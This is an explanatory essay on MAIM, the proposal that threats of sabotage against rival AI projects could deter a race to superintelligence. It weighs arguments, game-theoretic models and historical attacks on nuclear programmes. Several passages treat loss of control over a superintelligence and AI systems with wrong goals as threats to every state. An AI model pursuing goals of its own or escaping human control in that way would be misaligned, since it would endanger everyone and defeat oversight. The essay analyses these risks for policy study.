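# Can Threats of Sabotage Stably Deter a Race to Superintelligence?

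## What does it mean to deter a superintelligence race by sabotage?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed condition in which any state that tries to dominate others through artificial intelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. Deterrence is one part of a wider strategy that also includes using AI to make the United States more competitive and keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors (*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*,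 2025).

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It exceeds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs most such tasks at least as well as humans. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. They report that many experts now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived, but they treat superintelligence as a theoretical possibility for now. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it.

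### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterring a state means persuading it not to do something it would otherwise do, by making it expect a bad outcome. Deterrence by denial makes the act less likely to succeed. A country that mines its harbours, for example, discourages an invasion by sea because the landing would probably fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation even if the act succeeds. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, describes an example in which the United States would commit in advance to responses such as economic sanctions against states that steal or attack American AI systems.

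MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because the would-be winner has to fear that its project will not work. A response severe enough to do damage beyond the AI project would add deterrence by punishment.

A second distinction is between preventive and preemptive attacks. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. A preemptive attack responds to an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai. Writers on MAIM do not use the two terms consistently. Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote of preventive sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, prefer "preemption", arguing that states would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence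 as an imminent threat to their existence. The choice of term matters because governments have generally found preemption easier to excuse than prevention. By the ordinary definitions, an attack on a project still months or years from its goal is preventive.

The last term is the secure second strike: the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons even after being attacked first. Missile submarines are the standard means, because an attacker cannot count on finding them all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for why this keeps the peace. Suppose that a first strike succeeds with probability π and then brings a prize worth V; that if it fails it brings a nuclear war costing D; and that it costs I to attempt in either case. Waiting is worth roughly zero. Striking then pays only if V is greater than

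(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, values chosen purely for illustration, then with a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, any prize above about 12 justifies the attack. With a 10% chance, the prize must exceed 910, and the threshold rises without limit as π falls towards zero. When π is low, both sides can safely wait. In the same model, the loser of an AGI race has no second strike, because the winner would dominate it in every domain. Any action the loser takes must therefore come before the race ends, and MAIM is a theory about what it would do.

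### The argument of 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence, and so to superhuman scientists and engineers, could develop new weapons and perhaps the means to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. They put less weight on any particular weapon than on the state's ability to produce and field each new breakthrough before anyone else. The result would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist the state militarily.

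The policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney have objected that a lead of that size seems implausible while the leading American and Chinese developers are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the gap could widen abruptly once AI systems do AI research and development without humans, rather than assisting human researchers as they do now. They call this an intelligence recursion. Each generation of systems would build a better one, and the state that started first might pull away before the others had begun. Hendrycks and Khoja also treat starting such a recursion as a red line, the act that is supposed to trigger sabotage.

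On this argument, a rival has reason to want the project stopped whether or not it expects the leading state to keep control of its superintelligence. If the state keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. If it loses control, the system itself may threaten everyone, including the leading state and its allies. Hendrycks and Khoja think loss of control is a serious possibility, because humans would supervise very little of a research process that ran at machine speed.

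The leading state may not be able to calm these fears with a promise. Foreign governments might fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling", the use of such an advantage to undermine their country's very survival. Hendrycks and Khoja think that American assurances of peaceful intent would not comfort Russia, for one. Delaney explains in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, that once the United States had a decisive advantage, the ordinary pressures that hold states to their word would no longer bind it to its earlier promises. He does allow that it might leave China alone out of self-interest, since even if American victory were guaranteed, a few surviving Chinese warheads could still reach American cities.

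Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states will try to disable a rival's AI project if they expect it to lead to their subjugation or to catastrophe, and that they can do so because frontier AI development is currently exposed to sabotage by capable states. In their account, the leading state holds back because it expects that it would lose its project and perhaps start a wider conflict. This requires no signed agreement, and the logic is the same whichever state is ahead.

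Much of this chain depends on what governments believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that security officials may worry more and more about the threat of a decisive advantage even while it remains deeply uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, but even if he is right, sabotage may be no less likely if governments believe otherwise. Governments could also make the opposite error. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, in which case they would have no motive to attack data centres.

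The same authors find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over a feared shift in power during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again, especially if it could see that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. They argue that intelligence services already have a mandate to spy on foreign technology, and military cyber commands to prepare disruptions, so neither needs to believe in superintelligence before getting ready.

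Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the chain, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He notes that the roles could be reversed, and that Russia may have more reason to attack than China does because it has little prospect of competing in AI. He gives a probability of about 70% that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence; about 60% that, if it does expect this, China will take actions that delay American AI by at least six months; and about 60% that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives roughly 25%.

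The figures are one analyst's judgement, useful mainly for showing how quickly the combined probability falls when several fairly likely steps must all hold. Delaney's second step, as he words it, requires attacks that cause a delay. If the threat alone kept the United States from racing and China never attacked, the step would count as false even though deterrence had worked perfectly. His 25% is therefore closer to the chance that sabotage slows a race than to the chance that the fear of sabotage prevents one.

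### Keeping the balance steady

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this standoff would be dangerous if unregulated, and much of their proposal consists of measures to reduce the danger. They arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile steps that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open attacks on AI facilities to wider hostilities. If rivals discuss the ladder and understand it in the same way, a state targeted by a mild step can treat it as a warning and change course, when it might otherwise have mistaken it for the start of a war.

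Building data centres far from cities puts fewer civilians in danger if the centres are attacked, which lowers the pressure on the victim to retaliate. Transparency about AI projects lets a government show that it is running ordinary commercial services and not making a bid for dominance, so that a rival does not act on a false alarm. Inspections of data centres would make it possible to check such claims, and Hendrycks and colleagues envision AI systems doing part of the checking.

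Of the measures, the advice against fortification is the hardest to reconcile with ordinary security policy. A state that heavily hardens its AI projects against attack removes the vulnerability that deterrence depends on, and its rivals may conclude that it is preparing to break out. Critics dispute both the advice and the idea that states would follow it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state does fortify its projects and refuses every demand for openness, its rivals at least learn what it intends, and it has diverted resources from research to protection.

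The standoff is supposed to be temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they do not mean it to persist for decades, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe holding off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an agreed system for verifying each other's compliance. They think the threat of sabotage would persuade reluctant governments to negotiate, since no state will open its data centres to foreigners without a strong reason. MAIM can therefore succeed on its own terms without lasting as long as nuclear deterrence has, provided it lasts until verification works.

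### An earlier proposal to use force

The idea of attacking data centres to stop superintelligence had reached a wide audience two years earlier. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had spent two decades warning about advanced AI, called in TIME for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He proposed that states track every specialised chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

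Many readers took this for a call to use nuclear weapons. Within days he clarified that he meant conventional strikes and supported the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons, but was asking states to accept the risk that the target might retaliate. He cited Osirak as a precedent, and conceded that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to enforce a rule on a country that had never signed it. He also insisted that the allies announce well in advance what would make them use force, so that no one would build a cluster thinking the threat was a bluff.

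Like Yudkowsky's proposal, MAIM involves a willingness to threaten force against an AI project, but the two have little else in common. Yudkowsky wanted a coalition to enforce a ban that also bound its own members, because he expected superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who built it. He told governments not to frame the issue as a conflict of national interests. Hendrycks and colleagues take that conflict as given and try to base deterrence on it. Under MAIM, each state protects its own survival, and AI development below the danger line continues.

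### Description and recommendation

Delaney's review separates two claims that both go by the name MAIM. The descriptive claim is that rivals' threats of sabotage will keep any one state from developing superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that relying on this deterrence is the safest path likely to be available, so states should strengthen it and, while it holds, raise their AI capabilities slowly and in step with each other.

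*Superintelligence Strategy* is not quite consistent about whether MAIM already exists. Its abstract says that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but an FAQ answer near the end says only that such a regime "may soon exist". The more cautious wording fits the public record better. *AI Security Priorities* describes the absence of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap in American policy, and the strategy it recommends would protect American AI from sabotage, which is nearly the opposite of accepting mutual vulnerability. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. That is a reason to expect attacks, but attackers with that motive need not care about superintelligence.

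The American talk of winning, from the commission's proposed Manhattan Project to President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", also does not sound like that of a deterred state. A defender of the descriptive claim can reply that this kind of deterrence would only take effect near the red line, and that preparations for sabotage would be secret. Both replies are fair, but they make the claim very hard to check before it matters.

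The normative claim is independent of the descriptive one. Someone might think sabotage likely and want to prevent it, or think it unlikely and wish states took the idea more seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks; they recommend that states shape a danger they believe will exist anyway. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated joint slowdown, and an uninterrupted American race. How one ranks a policy that makes the first two more likely and the third less likely depends on how bad one thinks a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help in making AI safe, and how one values a future shared with China against one that the United States dominates. Those who prefer MAIM should therefore want data centres in remote places and a China that is alert to the danger, while those who prefer an American race should want hardened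 data centres and a credible promise of severe retaliation against saboteurs.

The proposal's declared supporters are closely connected to its origin. Hendrycks and Khoja both work at the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, has urged policymakers to adopt the strategy. Critics of the proposal include Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, Wildeford and Delaney, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Jason Ross Arnold, who argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough for the threat to work.

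## When would a threat of sabotage change a rival's choice?

A threat deters only if the state that faces it would sooner give way than go ahead. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis breaks this requirement down into seven conditions, drawing partly on *Understanding Deterrence* by Michael Mazarr of RAND:

1. No state can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
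2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. Others believe that it is able to carry out its threat.
5. Others believe that it is willing to, despite what this would cost it.
6. The threatened loss outweighs what the other state hopes to gain.
7. The other state takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

His example is the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China could hardly launch such a large-scale attack unnoticed. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but the implied red line is the start of the attack. The threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic damage, and it works if China believes it and would rather avoid those consequences than take Taiwan.

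Abecassis thinks MAIM meets the conditions much less well. Its main flaw, in his view, is the lack of a clear red line that a foreign government could monitor. He also expects sabotage to delay an AI project without ending it, which weakens the case that the attacker has the capability to deter a rival. He doubts that the attacker would have the will to follow through, because an open attack could start a wider conflict, although he allows that escalating in steps might convince a rival that the attacker is serious.

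*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategic scenarios for advanced AI, lists only two requirements for a stable regime of sabotage threats. Each side must be able to see enough of the other's work, and each must be able to sabotage it. Both requirements are sensible, but neither concerns what the other state wants. A government might know that its rivals were watching and could sabotage its project, and still think superintelligence worth the risk.

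### A threshold for racing

Suppose that a government is deciding whether to race. Success brings a gain G. The project costs C whether or not it succeeds. With probability s, a rival sabotages it successfully, in which case the racing state gains nothing and also suffers any further punishment P. On average, racing is then worth

(1 − s)G − C − sP.

If holding back is worth zero, racing does not pay when

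s > (G − C) / (G + P).

Let G be 100 and C be 10. If the only punishment is losing the project, the threshold is 90/100, so sabotage must succeed more than 90% of the time to make racing worse than not racing. An added punishment of 50 lowers the threshold to 90/150, or 60%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the gain from superintelligence in any unit. The formula is useful only for showing what moves the threshold and in which direction.

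To stop a project by sabotage, a rival has to notice it, decide to act, and then succeed. If the three steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 97% for the overall chance of successful sabotage to be 90%, and about 84% for it to be 60%. The racing government's choice depends on its own estimate of that chance, so if it has too much faith in its defences, it will race even when its rivals could easily stop it.

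Holding back may also be dangerous. Suppose a state that holds back runs a 20% risk that someone else gets ahead and inflicts a loss of 100. Holding back is then worth −20, and with a punishment of 50 the threshold rises to 110/150, or about 0.73. Without punishment it rises above 1, so even certain sabotage would not deter the state from racing. These figures assume that a state that races escapes the danger even if its project fails, perhaps because it keeps its researchers and what they have learned. If it faces the same 20% risk after sabotage, the thresholds are about 0.65 with punishment and 0.92 without.

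The table gives the chance of successful sabotage needed to make racing unprofitable. Each row changes one thing in the original example, except the third, which builds on the second.

| Change to the example | No punishment | Punishment of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Holding back carries a 20% risk of losing 100 | Above 1 | 0.73 |
| The same risk remains after sabotage | 0.92 | 0.65 |
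| Sabotage destroys only half the gain | Above 1 | 0.90 |
| Holding back brings a benefit of 20 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| The gain is 1,000 instead of 100 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The last row is a problem for MAIM because MAIM's supporters describe the prize as enormous. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis makes the same point without the arithmetic. He doubts that delay alone would discourage a state that hoped for world dominance or feared subjugation, so he thinks the threat would have to include attacks on things other than AI. That would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which he considers more likely to escalate.

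However, a very large prize does make the threat more believable. Suppose the rival expects a 20% chance of losing 100 if the project goes ahead, and sabotage works 60% of the time. An attack then reduces its expected loss by 12, so it will attack only if it expects to lose less than 12 from retaliation. If it is certain to lose 100, that threshold rises to 60. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage therefore strengthens both the temptation to race and the will to sabotage, and the logic of MAIM does not guarantee that the will to sabotage grows faster.

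The formula also assumes that governments care only about average outcomes. Abecassis notes that states are often averse to risk, and that a high chance of losing a huge investment or starting a conflict might deter leaders even if racing had the better average outcome. If a government gives losses twice the weight of gains, the threshold for a punishment of 50 drops from 0.60 to about 0.43. But a cautious government also gives extra weight to the danger of falling behind. If holding back carries the 20% risk of losing 100, its threshold rises to about 0.62.

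Abecassis gives other reasons to be wary of relying on caution. Leaders may accept unusual risks out of fear or ambition, and a government may let private companies press ahead because it fears that any intervention would spoil its chance of winning. He also doubts that either the United States or China is satisfied enough with the present balance to leave it alone.

The odds of successful sabotage may also change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but warns that better surveillance and stronger defences could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. Deterrence would then depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. In the formula, P has to rise to make up for a fall in s, so a regime that began with covert sabotage could end up relying on the threat of open war.

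### What a state loses by complying

Soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, RAND researchers argued that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a rival. According to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a state that halts its AI development bears "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". It loses the programme in both cases, but if it races, it has a chance of escaping sabotage.

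This argument corresponds to the formula with no punishment and a small project cost. If C and P are both zero, the threshold is exactly 1, and racing resembles a free lottery ticket. The argument weakens as the project cost rises, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that fortification is expensive. If protection raised the project's cost from 10 to 30, the threshold without punishment would fall from 0.90 to 0.70.

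But protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed, which may matter more. Suppose a project costs 10, would be worth 100 if it succeeded, and has a 95% chance of being stopped by sabotage if it is unprotected. Racing then loses 5 on average. If the state spends another 20 on defences and reduces that chance to 60%, racing gains 10 on average. Defence on that scale may not be technically possible, but its cost alone does not make it a bad investment.

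Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fortification reveals a state's intentions, which could deter it by inviting punishment. They write that rivals who were sure of a bid for dominance could "justifiably consider sober next steps", a phrase that leaves the punishment undefined. Anything severe enough to offset a very large prize would probably reach well beyond the AI programme, as Abecassis expected the threat to do.

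Their better answer is the suggestion that states should tie their threats to especially risky methods, such as automated AI research, and so give rivals a reason to choose safer ones. Rehman and colleagues treat compliance as the loss of the whole programme. If a state could keep its commercial AI by complying, but might lose much of its computing capacity to sabotage, complying would no longer be equivalent to being sabotaged. In the example, a benefit of 20 from holding back lowers the threshold without punishment to 0.70, as does a rise of 20 in the project's cost.

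The size of that benefit depends on how narrowly states can define what is banned. Abecassis observes that AI abilities tend to advance together, so a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. A ban wide enough to cover the dangerous work might therefore cover much of the profitable work, and complying would again look like giving up the programme.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, since it would slow a determined rival down and push it towards less dangerous methods. Even if correct, this argument supports sabotage more than deterrence. If the rival races anyway, other states have to carry out their threats or abandon them. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect this to happen, because they do not believe that a state that expected such a response would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences.

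### Striking first and striking back

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr has since objected to the nuclear comparison itself, writing that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", or mutual assured destruction. He argues that nuclear peace rested on each superpower's secure second strike, whereas peace under MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first. He concedes that both superpowers experimented with first-strike weapons and plans for fighting a nuclear war, but he thinks political leaders always understood that a large attack would be futile.

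The difference matters most for timing. A state with a secure second strike can wait after an ambiguous radar warning and still retaliate later, but a threat of sabotage is useless once the rival has won the race. Mazarr points out that a state which reached superintelligence before an attack came could block it, which would in effect give that state a veto over its rival's strategy. A government that is unsure how close its rival is therefore has a reason to act early, on weak evidence. In their joint commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had already warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near paranoia.

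Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such criticism judges MAIM by the wrong standard. They describe the comparison with nuclear deterrence as a teaching device and say that the argument rests on features particular to AI. Under MAIM, states would disrupt a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack to retaliate against. They consider the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme a closer parallel. They add that nuclear deterrence has worked even when its assumptions did not fully hold.

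Deterrence can work without a second strike. A mined harbour, for example, discourages an invasion even if its owner could not retaliate afterwards. The comparison with Iran is less reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack, while the United States and China both have them. Sabotage also differs from a minefield because a government must decide when to carry it out. During the Cold War, the ability to retaliate after an attack gave governments time to decide.

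Hendrycks and Khoja agree with Mazarr that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early or mistaken attacks. But they attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence and say that MAIM's talks, escalation ladders and inspections would reduce it. Mazarr thinks that a standing threat to attack on ambiguous evidence would add to the danger.

They also disagree about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects a long series of small steps, uneven across fields, with no single moment when one state gains absolute dominance. If he is right, states have less need to strike first and more time to decide whether to. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that automated AI research could open a sudden gap between states, states have more reason to threaten sabotage, but they also face the most pressure to attack early.

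### What the formal models assume

Game theorists have built several models of the race, and the results depend heavily on what states can do in each model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, treats sabotage as an explicit policy. Its first game is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, played once. Each player in such a game does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In Root's version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own policy.

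He then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce. Each makes the competition more intense and less stable. He finds conditions under which the two countries might cooperate only when he includes risks that accumulate and threaten both, such as misuse, proliferation or AI systems with the wrong goals.

Root's opening result supports the prediction that states would sabotage each other, but it weakens the case for deterrence. A deterrent threat includes an implicit promise that a state that holds back will not be attacked. In the one-shot game, each state prefers sabotage even if the other restrains itself, so restraint offers no protection. If a cautious programme is as likely to be attacked as a reckless one, the prospect of attack gives a government little reason to be cautious.

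Abecassis has seen something similar in two tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments involved. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He cautions that this is a small sample. The pattern is stable in a sense, but the two sides are still racing, and both are under constant attack.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents another RAND model, which leaves out sabotage and identifies when restraint is possible at all. In the model, exactly one of two identical countries will develop AGI first. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and if either accelerates, both incur a penalty that represents catastrophic risk. The temptation to accelerate equals the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the difference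 in value between winning and losing. If acceleration raises a country's chance from 50% to 75%, and winning is worth 80 more than losing, the temptation is worth 20. If the shared penalty is below 20, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. Above 20, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

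Repeated play can help sustain cooperation in this model, unlike in Root's. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the ordinary returns from AI before then matter more, and cooperation can last as long as a steady pace yields higher returns than racing.

A bleaker result comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the source of the formula for a nuclear first strike given earlier. In its model of the AI race, preemption means deploying AGI before the rival does. The players are two identical, risk-neutral states, and the winner takes nearly everything. Let a be the chance that the deployed system is safe, V the value of winning, I the cost of deployment, and D the harm that each state suffers if the system is not safe. Deploying first is then worth

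aV − (1 − a)D − I,

and letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − a)D. The difference is aV − I. The catastrophe has dropped out, because it strikes both states equally whoever causes it. If D is 100, I is 1 and a is one half, a state prefers to go first whenever winning is worth more than 2, although deployment has a negative expected value unless winning is worth more than 102. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse. In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of the argument for a general audience, Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first.

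The result depends on the assumption that if one state holds back, its rival will deploy, and the model gives neither state any means of stopping the other. Suppose instead that sabotage makes the first state that tries to deploy fail with probability 0.6, and that neither state deploys after a failure. The value at which going first becomes attractive then rises from 2 to 5. If the failed state also suffers a punishment of 50, that value rises to 155. The harm from a catastrophe still cancels out, so most of the deterrence comes from fear of punishment, as in the simpler formula.

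*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion because it assumes that restraint has a different effect. In its model, two states choose once between racing and pausing, which here means putting safety first at the expense of speed. A state that pauses can still win. If it does, there is no chance of catastrophe, whereas a win by a racing state brings a 15% chance, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

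The outcome depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe victory. In a model of a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, a state should pause even if its rival races. Between those values, racing and pausing are both stable, and the states need to trust each other to reach the better outcome. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can then be confident that a sprint would succeed. If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, while the other may prefer to race to catch up.

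Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states would choose repeatedly, under domestic political pressure and with different beliefs about the danger. They think governments' estimates of the danger are rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they do not measure how much advantage a government would give up to reduce the risk.

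The two models give different results because in one a state that waits faces the same catastrophe, while in the other its caution makes a catastrophe less likely. Which is closer to the truth depends on whether anything would stop a rival that kept racing. A reliable threat of sabotage might, and a state could then pause without trusting its rival. This is probably the best case for MAIM that the models offer, but neither includes the threat, so neither tests whether a rival would believe it. Inspections might serve the same purpose, although *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that a pause holds only while the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either side gains.

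### Delaney's estimate

Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that MAIM slows AI development, the product of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. He separately asks whether the resulting arrangement would last for years or decades. That would depend on verification, because without it each side would be tempted to break out first.

His second step already includes a six-month delay, so his figures imply a 42% chance of such a delay (0.7 × 0.6). The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way.

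Delaney multiplies the figures because he considers the premises "largely independent". He does not need independence, since he defines each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. But China's decision to attack depends on how it expects the United States to respond, as he notes, so a reader who changes one figure should usually change another. A reader who puts the chance that the United States would back down at 90% should also raise the chance that China attacks, perhaps to 80%, for a total of about 50%. A reader who puts the chance of American retreat at 30% might lower the chance of an attack to 40%, for a total of about 8%. Changing only the American figure would give 38% and 13%, a narrower range that makes the estimate look considerably firmer than it is.

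Delaney writes that if the United States expected China to attack, and expected to back down itself, its best course might be not to start racing, or at least not to race visibly. A credible threat could therefore lead to a secret programme instead of restraint.

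## What did sabotage and air strikes do to nuclear programmes?

How well a threat of sabotage works as a deterrent depends partly on what sabotage usually achieves. The longest record comes from nuclear weapons programmes, which governments have attacked since 1942 with commandos, bombers, malware and assassins. Four facts matter about each attack: how much the attackers knew, what they damaged, how long the target took to recover, and what it did next.

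### Heavy water in Norway, 1942–1944

German physicists wanted heavy water, a rare form of water that helps to sustain a nuclear reaction, for their reactor experiments. Their only source was the Vemork plant in occupied Norway. The Allies knew the plant in detail because engineers who had worked there had escaped to Britain, but they knew much less about German work on a bomb. Germany had decided by mid-1942, before the first raid, not to attempt a full-scale weapons programme.

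That raid, in November 1942, failed when gliders carrying British soldiers crashed. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos destroyed the heavy-water equipment and about half a tonne of heavy water, but the Germans restarted the plant within months. American bombers attacked it in November 1943, killing about twenty Norwegian civilians and doing little harm to the heavy-water equipment. The Germans nevertheless gave up production there and tried to ship the remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing eighteen people.

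German scientists kept working with too little heavy water and never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, describes the raids as preventive because they were meant to deny Germany the option of a bomb. They succeeded, but only after four operations over fifteen months, and the best-executed raid interrupted heavy water production for only a few of those months. It is hard to say how much the campaign delayed a German bomb, because Germany was not close to building one.

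### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France in the mid-1970s. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and Israel believed him. But the reactor was poorly suited to making material for a bomb. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium it could have made per year: about 8 kilograms according to Israel, 4 according to France, 2 according to the Iraqis and 1 according to the CIA. A bomb needs several kilograms. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited regularly. Reiter thinks they would have noticed any attempt to make weapons material, and that France would then have cut off the fuel.

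Israel tried sabotage and assassination before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. In April 1979 explosions struck a French warehouse where the reactor's core was awaiting shipment. Bombs later went off at the offices of French and Italian suppliers, and assassins killed three scientists working on the project. None of this stopped it, as Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, recounted in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. When Prime Minister Menachem Begin proposed an air strike in October 1980, his deputy and his chief of military intelligence were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb, but Begin overrode them. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had begun operating.

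Two years later, the CIA judged in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the strike had been a significant setback but had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor because France declined to replace it.

Those who think the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought an American-led coalition in 1991. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the strike Reiter considers the best argued, proposed that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, a route that proved too difficult. Kenneth Pollack, formerly of the US National Security Council, argued that the delay did not need to be permanent because it lasted until the Gulf War, which ended Saddam's chances of getting a bomb.

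Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) agrees in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack on Osirak pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but finds that it also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Her policy brief adds that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to gain the experience it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor free of inspections.

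According to Reiter, after Israel bombed Osirak, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison, set him to work on a bomb, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, but the new work went on out of their sight. The State Department's intelligence branch had judged the setback temporary and predicted years of Iraqi efforts to evade inspectors, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

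Writers often say that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the strike to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it, a 17-fold rise in staff and a 25-fold rise in money. Reiter takes these figures from Jafar's memoir and a February 2003 television interview with Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who had defected. Reiter also notes that a former weapons inspector who had once written with Hamza came to think Hamza exaggerated his experience. Elsewhere, the History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* reports Hamza's estimate as 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years, while the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes Saddam committing to a tenfold increase in both scientists and money at the main research site.

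The sources agree that Iraq's nuclear effort grew much larger after the strike, but their estimates of how many times larger are not very reliable. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq had no weapons programme before the strike, the original 400 scientists must have worked on general nuclear research, and the comparison is between research staff and weapons programme staff.

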